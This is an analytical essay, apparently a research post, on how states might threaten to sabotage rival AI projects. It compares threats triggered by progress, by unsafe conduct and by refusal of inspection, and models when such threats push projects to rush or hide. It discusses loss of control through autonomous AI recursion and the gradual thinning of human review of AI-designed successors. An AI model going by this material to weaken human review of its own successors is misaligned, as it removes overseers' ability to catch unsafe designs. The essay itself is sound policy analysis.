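# Designing threats against AI projects that reward safety instead of punishing it

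## Threats against AI projects and the choice of what triggers them

States have long used threats to keep rivals from acquiring weapons they feared. Since 2025, a small literature has examined whether they could do the same with superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might use it to dominate other states or might lose control of it, and the others would suffer either way. They can respond with coercion, the use of threats to influence another party's choice, by warning the leading project that they will sabotage it.

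Suppose one state, the threatener, announces that it will disable any foreign project that comes close to superintelligence. A second state, the target, has a project whose engineers think they are getting close. The target can slow down and trust the threatener to leave a slower project alone, hide the work from foreign intelligence services, or try to finish before the threatener attacks. The last option is the most worrying because the quickest way to save time is to cut testing and oversight, so the threat may increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Since the threat punishes nearness to superintelligence, taking more care prolongs the target's exposure to attack without protecting it.

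The case is hypothetical, but people in Washington now openly discuss its elements. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes considers what a state might do if its rival were winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks). The state could sabotage the rival's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes also wants the United States to plan for military strikes on Chinese data centers, though he calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

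### What a threat contains

A coercive threat has four parts. The demand is what the threatener wants the target to do or not do. The trigger is the behavior that will bring punishment, and the penalty is the punishment itself. The fourth part is coercive assurance, an often unspoken promise to withhold the penalty if the target complies. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, about threats in general, that a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in.

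A threat's demand (what the threatener wants) is easy to confuse with its trigger (what the threatener punishes). The two may differ because the threatener cannot observe whether its demand is met. For instance, it might want a rival not to lose control of an AI system, but threaten sabotage if the rival assembles more than a certain amount of computing power. To avoid sabotage, the rival then has to stay under that limit, however well it controls its AI system.

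MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, gives a similar breakdown, with seven conditions for a threat to succeed. The first three concern the "red line" that triggers the threat: the target cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the threatener can monitor it, and the threatener can communicate it clearly. The target must also believe that the threatener can carry out the threat and that it would do so. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target must respond to incentives. None of the seven concerns what happens to a target that stays behind the line, and MIRI raises assurances only at the end, as a subject for further research. This omission matters because a government deciding whether to cross a line will also consider how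 it would fare if it held back.

Threats can also be divided into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence threatens harm to keep another party from starting something. MIRI's example is the American effort to dissuade China from invading Taiwan, with military intervention and economic damage as the possible penalties. Compellence threatens or applies harm until another party does something. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) recommends that the United States be ready to use compellence, in the form of a threat of "throttling", to bring China into a mutual deal on the pace of AI development.

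Writers on AI sabotage mostly discuss deterrence, but much of what they want is compellence. A target can comply with a deterrent threat by carrying on as before, so no one has to know that it gave way. Compellence demands a visible change, such as stopping a project already under way or opening a data center to foreign inspectors, and governments tend to find that harder to accept.

The penalty can deter by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that it can repel an invasion. Punishment harms the actor even if the act succeeds, as economic sanctions do. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while attacking a country's other industries because it has such a project is punishment. MIRI notes that analysts often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, if it works.

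Sabotage may not work well enough against AI projects. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they can restore a version saved before the damage. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed development but never stopped it. MIRI admits that this is a limited sample. If it is at all representative, a determined target might accept the damage and keep going, and the threatener would then have to fall back on punishment.

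### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for threats of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

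They expect states to threaten sabotage because every outcome of a rival's bid for superintelligence looks bad to them. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone's survival is at risk. If the rival keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly, through new weapons or the ability to find the submarines and mobile launchers that other states rely on for nuclear deterrence. Other states can therefore decide to act without working out which outcome is more likely.

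Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if research overall ran only ten times faster than today, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think that a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control, because present safeguards are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. They also think that governments might go ahead anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials who feared losing an AI race might tolerate a risk of 10% or more.

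Even someone who doubts parts of this argument can expect the threats, because the case for MAIM depends on leaders believing that a rival's lead endangers them, whether or not they are right. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

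Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" but would leave ordinary commercial AI services alone. They list means of sabotage ranging from covert interference through open cyberattack to physical attack on data centers and, in dire circumstances, wider hostilities. They want rivals to understand this escalation ladder in advance, and they deny that they are advocating attacks.

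"Superintelligence Strategy" also claims that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Large data centers are hard to bury or defend, and insiders and hackers can reach what is inside, so a state seeking a monopoly must assume that its rivals will disable its project before it is finished. On this view, MAIM doesn't need a treaty, but it does need the states to all recognize these facts.

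The claim about vulnerability is plausible. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the threat of sabotage alone might keep AI progress slow if projects stay visible and vulnerable to attack. They think both conditions probably hold for as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

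Vulnerability becomes a threat only when somebody makes a demand and the target knows what it is. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the current strategic picture in their abstract, but as a dynamic that "may soon exist" in an appendix. MIRI asks why, beyond export controls, the world has not seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists a national AI deterrence strategy among its priorities and says it would fill a significant gap in American policy. That strategy is meant to deter foreign theft and sabotage of American AI systems, so adopting it would mean threatening to punish the sabotage that MAIM is supposed to rely on.

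*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes MAIM from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM rivals disrupt a project before it succeeds, when they see it as an imminent threat. This difference matters for the target in the opening case because a state might escape sabotage by finishing its project faster, whereas it can't escape nuclear retaliation by attacking faster as long as the other side's weapons survive.

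Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI program as by having it sabotaged, because the program is gone either way. A government that accepts this reasoning has little to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a state bent on racing, because it would have to divert money from research to protection and might choose less risky methods if rivals reserved their most severe threats for the riskiest ones. That answer already changes what triggers the threat, from getting ahead to getting ahead in a particular way.

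Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more hopeful about the basic scheme. They argue that mutual deterrence makes both sides slow their own AI development, whereas a race would make both speed up. They worry mainly that projects might become hard to sabotage, which would leave only the threat of missile attack and a dangerously unstable standoff. Their conclusion holds if the target expects the threat to be carried out in time to stop it. If the target thinks it can finish first, the same threat gives it a reason to hurry, and much then depends on which behavior triggers the threatened action.

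### Three triggers

A threatener can attach the same penalty to quite different kinds of behavior. The table lists the three that matter here, each with a demand a government might make. Verification means any way of checking what a project is doing, including satellites and spies. Inspection is the kind of verification that requires the target to consent to access.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Example demand |
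|---|---|---|
| Progress trigger | Advancing toward a given level of AI capability, however carefully | Do not build an AI that outperforms your best human researchers. |
| Conduct trigger | Developing AI in a specified unsafe way | Do not let AI systems design their successors without human review. |
| Refusal trigger | Refusing agreed or demanded verification | Admit inspectors to your largest data center within 30 days. |

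A threat triggered by progress applies equally to careful and reckless projects once they reach the same capability. If the trigger is unsafe conduct, a careful project can keep advancing, and its safety work protects it from attack. If the trigger is refusing access, the target can avoid attack by granting access, even while the two governments still disagree about which methods are unsafe.

The MAIM texts mix elements of all three. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". That is a progress trigger, since the disadvantage is just as large when the rival has developed its AI carefully. Yet they end by imagining a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of benefits. They would accept recursion under those conditions but otherwise expect states to sabotage it, so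 the manner of development must matter too. Hendrycks and Khoja make the conduct trigger explicit by proposing to tie threats to "especially risky development pathways", with recursion as their example.

A rival could object to recursion for two reasons. It is an unsafe research method, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible path to AI dominance. The second reason alone could make a rival fear it, so a target told only "no recursion" cannot tell whether the threatener would tolerate well-supervised recursion.

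Both texts contain a looser version of the refusal trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival confirms its belligerent intentions if it hardens its project against attack and dismisses demands for transparency, and that other states could then justifiably consider further steps. MIRI finds the leverage argument circular, because the threatening state needs inspection to know whether its rival has crossed a line, but needs a credible threat about that line to obtain the inspection. Making refusal itself the trigger partly avoids this problem, because a government knows when another has turned its inspectors away. The government would still need something to punish, and MIRI suggests that this might have to be assets with no clear link to dangerous AI.

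The promise is the least developed part of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues say that transparency would reduce the risk of sabotage and spare everyday AI services. This is a prediction about how rivals would behave, and no rival has committed to behaving that way. They also say that a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. A state could therefore satisfy one rival completely and still be attacked by another, or by the same rival if it changed its mind.

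A threatener could punish unsafe conduct and refusal of verification, but not progress itself, and let a target make its promise of safety believable by accepting inspection. Care would then protect a project, whereas under a threat triggered by progress it only delays the project. The threatener would also have to keep its word and hold back when a careful rival began to pull ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, says no superpower will accept a rival pulling ahead. It is unclear whether such a threat could avoid causing the rush it was meant to prevent.

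## How the trigger changes the incentive to rush

A small model can show when a threat gives an AI project an incentive to rush. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate real risk.

Imagine a project that can reach superintelligence by a fast route or a careful one. The fast route takes 12 months and has an 80% chance of avoiding a serious accident. The careful route adds six months of testing and oversight, which raise that chance to 95%. Along the way, the threatener may disable the project, or a rival may finish first. The project's chance of success is

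success = p × exp(−(h + r) × T)

*p* is the chance of no accident, *T* is the number of months the route takes, *h* is the monthly rate of disabling attacks, and *r* is the monthly rate at which a rival finishes first, held at 1% throughout. The exponential term is the chance that neither a disabling attack nor a rival's finish comes within *T* months.

Without a threat, the careful route is more likely to succeed, with a chance of 0.95 × exp(−0.18), or 0.79, compared with 0.80 × exp(−0.12), or 0.71, for the fast route. The careful route gives the rival six more months, but its lower accident risk outweighs that.

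Under a progress trigger, the threatener attacks any advanced project at a rate of 5% a month, whatever its methods. The target's chance of success falls to 0.39 on the fast route and 0.32 on the careful one, so it does better by rushing. The threat reduces the chance of success more on the careful route because the project has to survive for 18 months instead of 12.

Under a conduct trigger, the threatener still attacks fast projects at a rate of 5% a month, but the rate for careful projects drops to 1%, which allows for some mistakes and broken promises. The careful route now has a 0.66 chance of success, against 0.39 for the fast one, so the target again has a reason to be careful.

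The table adds the chance that a project reaches the end and then causes an accident, which is (1 − *p*) times the exponential term.

| Route and threat | Chance of success | Chance of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, no threat | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Careful, no threat | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Fast, attacked at 5% a month | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Careful, attacked at 5% a month | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Careful, attacked at 1% a month | 0.66 | 0.03 |

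The progress trigger stops more than 40% of fast projects before they finish, but it raises the chance of an accident from 4% to 10% because it leads the target to switch from the careful route to the fast one. A much harsher progress trigger, at about 12% a month, would let only one fast project in five finish, bringing the chance of an accident back to 4%. A moderate threat can therefore make an accident more likely than either no threat or a very harsh one.

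With subscripts *c* for careful and *f* for fast, the careful route is better whenever

ln(p_c / p_f) > (h_c + r) × T_c − (h_f + r) × T_f

The left side is the safety gained by taking care, here 0.17, and the right side is the additional risk of interruption. If the attack rate is the same on both routes, the condition becomes h + r < 0.17 / 6, or about 2.9% a month. The rival accounts for one percentage point of that, so a progress trigger makes this target rush once the attack rate passes about 1.9%.

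A conduct trigger requires less trust in the threatener. If fast projects face a 5% monthly risk of attack, being careful remains the better choice until the monthly risk for careful projects reaches about 4%. The target therefore only has to believe that care will make an attack noticeably less likely.

### Mistakes and hiding

That margin shrinks when the threatener has trouble telling the two kinds of project apart. If it recognizes only half of the fast projects, a fast project faces an attack rate of 2.5%, and its chance of success rises to 0.53. The threatener treats careful projects the same as before, but the careful route's break-even falls from about 4% to about 2.3% because being careful now avoids less risk of attack.

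In general, the careful route's break-even attack rate is about 0.6% plus two thirds of the rate for fast projects. The two thirds is the ratio of the fast route's 12 months to the careful route's 18. If careful projects face less than two thirds of the attack rate that fast ones do, no threat, however severe, will cause a rush, but above that ratio a severe enough threat will.

Suppose a threatener catches 50% of fast projects and mistakes 40% of careful projects for fast ones. If it attacks every project it believes to be fast at a rate of 5% a month, the actual rates are 2.5% for fast projects and 2% for careful ones. The careful route is still better, at 0.55 against 0.53. If the threatener triples the severity and makes the same mistakes, the fast route is better, at 0.29 against 0.27. A government frustrated by poor intelligence might be tempted to make its threats harsher, which in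 this case would encourage the recklessness it wanted to punish. How often a real threatener would make such mistakes depends on which unsafe acts outsiders can observe.

The target can also hide. Suppose a secret project takes 14 months, faces an attack rate of 2%, and has a 75% chance of avoiding an accident because fewer people can check its work. Its chance of success is 0.49. Without a threat, that chance would be 0.65, lower than for either open route, so the target would have no reason to hide. Under the 5% progress trigger, however, hiding is more likely to succeed than rushing in the open. Hiding is also more dangerous, with a 16% chance of an accident, about four times that of an unthreatened careful project.

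A conduct trigger is also more demanding when projects can hide. A careful, open project does better than one that rushes openly as long as its attack rate stays below 4%, but it does worse than a hidden project once it expects a rate above about 2.6%. Openness can raise that expectation, since a project that shows outsiders its data centers also shows them where to strike. A target that doubts the threatener's promise might therefore hide, even if it would never have rushed openly.

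### What the example takes for granted

The model's most important assumption is that a project is no longer vulnerable once it finishes. Suppose the threatener could keep attacking for 24 months from the start, even if the project had finished. At a risk of 5% a month, both routes' chances of success would shrink by the same factor, and the careful route would still have the better chance, at 0.24 against 0.21. The careful route would also stay ahead if the threatener could strike only once, at a milestone that both routes must pass. A progress trigger rewards rushing only if rushing shortens the time during which an attack can succeed.

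A state with superintelligence might be able to protect itself or disable its rivals. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. If they are right, finishing first would end a state's exposure to attack and shift most of the danger to those who came second. That supports the assumption that finishing brings safety, although nobody can test it yet.

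The model also scores an accident, a successful attack and a rival's victory equally, at zero, which is implausible if the accident could kill the people making the decision. Suppose instead that the target considers an accident as far below an ordinary defeat as success is above it. A progress trigger could still reverse the incentive and make rushing the better choice, but only if it reached about 5.8% a month, rather than 1.9%. Fear of an accident would restrain the target less if it believed that holding back would leave its rival to cause the same accident.

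Giving up also scores zero, so the project never stops. That assumption matters for the claim in *Against racing to AGI* that mutual deterrence slows both sides. Suppose the target values a safe exit at 0.45 on the same scale. The 5% progress trigger then makes both open routes worse than quitting, as supporters of deterrence would hope, but hiding is still slightly better, at 0.49. Mutual threats would also slow the rival and reduce *r*, but that alone doesn't make the careful route the better choice. With *r* at zero and attacks at 5% a month, the fast route still scores 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the careful one.

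The model also leaves out the harm from conflict between the two states. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium in a world where countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. A trigger that restored the target's incentive to take care could still be a bad idea if using it started a war.

### Races in which nobody attacks

Economists and political scientists have modeled technology races for decades, and several groups have adapted this work to AI. Most of their models don't include sabotage, but they are still useful because the target of a threat already has reasons to hurry.

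*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show that competition reduces safety even without an attacker. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

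If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity and *n* is the number of teams. Cutting safety a little slightly raises a team's chance of winning, which is worth more when enmity is high. It also raises the risk that a win ends in disaster, which matters less when many competitors make winning unlikely. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces that chance to zero.

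More surprisingly, in the same two-team race at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn each other's capabilities. A team that sees a close competitor has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know its rival's capability has to guard against an average one. For a threatener that wants inspection, this suggests separating information about how a rival works, which a conduct trigger depends on, from information about how close the rival is to finishing, which can make teams rush. It may be hard to get one without the other.

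That model doesn't include time, so it can't represent a target that wants to shorten its exposure. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model that does, in which two states gain knowledge by chance over successive periods. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest of three levels of knowledge, deployment is perfectly safe. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but waiting gives the rival a chance to win.

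Their most relevant result concerns states that are only somewhat behind, which they call frustrated but capable laggards. A state that has fallen far behind gives up, and one that is level with its rival can often deploy the safer version. But a laggard may gamble on technology it barely understands if enmity is high and the gamble has a decent chance of working. Under those conditions, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

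Sabotage could create such a laggard. If attacks only slow a project, as in MIRI's tabletop exercises, a careful leader that lost several months of work might resume the race in second place, more hostile toward its rival and less patient. Stafford and colleagues don't model attacks, so this is an extrapolation from their result. The same concern applies to conduct triggers, since a project punished for one unsafe act may respond with worse ones if the punishment leaves it behind but still in the race.

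Demanding too little could also backfire. In one example from their model, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if it carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use a safer version. Making the technology somewhat safer can therefore increase the total danger by making states willing to use it. A threatener that extracted only modest safety improvements from a rival could have the same effect. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a concern when enmity is high, because hostile states may deploy the dangerous version anyway. States that threaten each other's AI projects are probably hostile, so the concern is probably smaller for them.

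### Penalties, rewards and promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) contains the closest published model to a conduct trigger. In the model, teams choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Unsafe work costs less and moves faster, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out the reckless team's gains. In the simulated population, teams tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy.

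Whether teams should take shortcuts depends on the risk. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, everyone gains from letting teams take shortcuts if the chance of disaster from always skipping precautions is below 33%. Above 78%, teams choose safety without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads because a team that cuts corners can always beat a careful one to the prize.

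Han and colleagues then introduce a team that works safely and slows down any rival that made an unsafe move in the previous round. This also slows the punisher. The punishment can stop the rival completely or even destroy its existing progress, which amounts to sabotage triggered by the rival's conduct. It reduces unsafe behavior in the middle range of risk, even if the punisher slows itself as much as its rival. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both teams, safe punishers have the advantage over reckless teams throughout that range.

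This is encouraging, but the model makes the threatener's job easy. Punishers see every unsafe move, never mistake a safe rival for a reckless one, and work safely themselves. Han and colleagues note that a team might attack a competitor merely to get ahead, for instance with a cyberattack, but they leave that case out. The model shows that punishing unsafe conduct may favor safety, but because its teams can't react to a threat by speeding up further or going into hiding, it can't show whether the threat of punishment would cause a rush.

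It does reveal a different drawback, which the researchers call over-regulation. When the risk of disaster is low, severe punishment that is easy to impose suppresses shortcuts that would have benefited everyone. A threatener that defined unsafe conduct too broadly would make the same mistake. Its target could then reasonably suspect that talk of safety was an excuse to hold it back, and would have less reason to choose methods the threatener called safe.

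Unlike punishment, rewards don't discourage useful shortcuts when the risk is low. In a variant of the model, some teams slow themselves down to help safe rivals speed up. In the middle range of risk, this generally works less well than punishment, except where it slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards if nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and see a stronger case for penalties once it is clear that the risk is high. Governments disagree about the risk from advanced AI, which is an argument for pairing any threat with something the target wants.

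The reward could be knowledge. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of technological competition, describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, the pact needs no outside enforcement because both states do better by keeping it.

Another option is to punish only teams that break a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams decide beforehand whether to commit to working safely. The commitment takes effect only if both sides accept it. If a team commits and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution punishes it. Teams that decline to commit aren't punished, even if they work unsafely.

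A team that declines to commit usually can't exploit a careful opponent, because most of the teams that are willing to commit work unsafely when they find no partner. The researchers report that this arrangement avoids over-regulation when risk is low and achieves more safety in the middle range than punishment alone. The punisher also doesn't have to judge how risky the technology is, because teams choose for themselves whether to commit. A refusal trigger would be harsher, because it would punish the team that declined. Its defenders would have to explain why the voluntary version isn't enough. The obvious reason is that a disaster might harm everybody, whereas in the 2021 model a reckless team loses only its own gains.

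All of these models assume something about how people respond to risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of those assumptions on 338 participants. Players in pairs repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The probability of a setback rose with that player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

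The setback worked much like an automatic penalty for unsafe conduct. But neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe move. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move, and players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own.

Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The direct effect of race position was barely significant in one version of their fullest statistical model and not significant in another. People playing a short game for money may also behave differently from governments. With those reservations, the result casts some doubt on whether harsher penalties improve a conduct trigger. In the worked example, a harsher penalty for fast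 projects always favors care as long as the threatener leaves careful ones alone, but the players seem to have paid more attention to their opponents than to the size of the penalty. If governments are similar, a threatener that cuts corners in its own project will have trouble persuading its target to be careful.

### Recent models and the missing combination

No model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give states both a choice about safety and the power to sabotage each other. A 2016 model by Bas and Coe comes close. As Stafford and colleagues describe it, one state tries to master a technology while another tries to deter it, but the second state isn't racing. Recent work on AI concentrates on the prior question of whether the technology's danger could restrain a race without threats.

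*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. In the model, the outcome depends mainly on how bad the states think a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest; otherwise both race, especially when neither is far ahead.

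A threat might make a difference in two situations between these extremes. In the first, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will exploit its restraint. A conduct trigger could help by making it less attractive to exploit a careful rival. In the second, the leader is willing to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Here the leader might threaten the laggard, which has the most to gain from skimping on safety. Both uses are inferences from Roussel and colleagues' model, which includes no such threats and so does not test them.

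*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a bleaker answer. It models the last stage of the race, when each state must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. If AGI goes wrong, both states suffer equally, whichever one deployed it, so the harm cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe would cost each state 10. By Tan's formulas, a state gains by deploying first once the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 3.75. Between those values, states rush to deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off. If a catastrophe would cost 100, the lower figure stays at 1.25 while the upper one rises to 26.25. Greater danger therefore widens the range in which states act against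 their own interests, without making them more cautious.

In Tan's model, a state gains no safety by waiting, because its rival's deployment exposes it to the same risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan's assumption seems right for a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but too pessimistic for one whose rival might still wait. A threat against unsafe projects could matter here if it convinced each state that the other would not get away with a reckless launch.

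*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms, which divide their resources between speed and safety. Firms sometimes race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt them anyway. But a firm that can convincingly commit to moving cautiously gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026). If states respond the same way, a threat that binds both sides could slow the race partly by making each side's caution believable to the other.

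Tan considers a penalty that closely resembles a conduct trigger. A developer would deposit money in advance and forfeit it by deploying AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. Since only the developer pays, the penalty doesn't cancel out, and a penalty of any size makes a premature launch less attractive. Tan calculates that removing the problem entirely would take a penalty twice as large as the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe. That sum is impossibly large for a global disaster, though somewhat overstated, because the penalty in the formula applies only when the AI fails, while the penalty in the written proposal applies to every uncertified launch.

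Even a heavy penalty leaves the prize intact, and a state that expects to lose its independence by coming second may accept the penalty in order to win. In Tan's analysis, verification helps early on, because a state that knows its rival is years from AGI has time to be careful. Near the end, verification can encourage rushing by showing a lagging state that it has almost lost and had better launch whatever it has. Tan proposes sharing the benefits. If the loser could count on half the prize, neither state would gain anything by launching first.

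## Threats triggered by unsafe conduct

A government that wants to punish unsafe AI development has to say which practices it considers unsafe. Hendrycks and Khoja focus mainly on intelligence recursion. Their argument that a threat can steer even a determined rival away from recursion works because a state that cares only about success still has to choose a method, and the threat makes recursion less likely to succeed.

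Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would alarm even the state's allies, since a loss of control would endanger them too. They also say most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. A threat against recursion would therefore require companies to change their plans.

### A dangerous method that is also a leap in capability

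Recursion is an awkward conduct trigger because it is both a way of working and a source of sudden progress. One project might have AI systems design their successors, with people examining every design before anyone trains it. In another, careful human researchers might find a better algorithm and reach the same capability just as quickly without recursion. A threatener that cared only about conduct would spare both projects, while one that feared domination would attack both. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage partly as self-defense against a rival seeking total power, and that argument also applies to the human researchers' breakthrough.

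Human review also slows research, and the relative slowdown grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose AI systems need ten days to design and test a successor, and reviewers need another five. Review makes each cycle 50% longer. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, it needs one day while the reviewers still need five, so each cycle takes six times as long as it would without review. A demand for review that slows the target only a little today could therefore take away most of its speed later.

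If care took longer, the incentive to be careful would be weaker. In the worked example, care added six months to a 12-month project. If it added 24 months, the target would choose the fast route even without a threat. Attacks on fast projects at a rate of 5% a month could still make the target careful, but only if it expected attacks on careful projects at a rate below about 1.5% a month, compared with 4% when care added six months.

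### Where to draw the line

A conduct trigger makes it easier to meet one of MIRI's seven conditions for a successful threat, the one about the size of the penalty. MIRI doubts that sabotage would deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, because the sabotage would probably only delay the state's project. But the penalty for using an unsafe method only has to outweigh what the project gains from that method. If skipping tests saves six months, an attack that delays the project by six months cancels the gain.

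The three conditions about the red line are harder to meet, and MIRI considers the lack of a line that meets them MAIM's main flaw.

A target can approach a recursion in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. People might review every design at first, then one in ten, then only a summary written by an AI. No single step would seem to justify an attack, yet the project would end up with a recursion. MIRI expects AI to speed up AI researchers' work smoothly, so there may be no obvious moment when assistance turns into autonomy.

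AI capabilities are also hard to separate and predict. A model trained to program better will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers wanted that. MIRI points out that developers cannot foresee even how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. They may need weeks to find out afterwards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its safety policy's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgment without being able to run the model. Engineers can also make a model more capable after it has passed its tests, by training it further or giving it tools and software that let it work as an agent.

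Unpredictable capabilities and later improvements are a bigger problem for progress triggers than for conduct triggers. A rule requiring human review of every successor applies however capable the successor turns out to be. But precautions are expensive, so developers tend to reserve the strictest ones for their strongest models. For example, OpenAI's expanded monitoring of training and evaluation applies to models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. A threatener that copied such a rule would have to judge a project's capability before judging its conduct.

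Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that demand "reasonable" behavior are vague too, but they still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold. They would start with a rough line and refine it in talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from mild early sabotage that it had gone too far.

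The power grid is a favorable example because a state knows whether it is attacking one and loses little by staying well away from that line. An AI developer, however, gains from every step toward automated research and may not notice which step goes too far. A conduct trigger must also be clear so that the target knows what will keep it safe. If the threat is vague, a careful project may fear it as much as a reckless one does, and in that case being careful no longer offers protection.

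The two sides also disagree about timing. MIRI objects that recursion is the latest point at which a threatener could draw the line, and that only a short step separates acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, from a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Even months could leave little time to respond. If a recursion took six months and foreign spies needed four to be sure it was under way, the threatener would have two months to warn the target, wait for a response and act.

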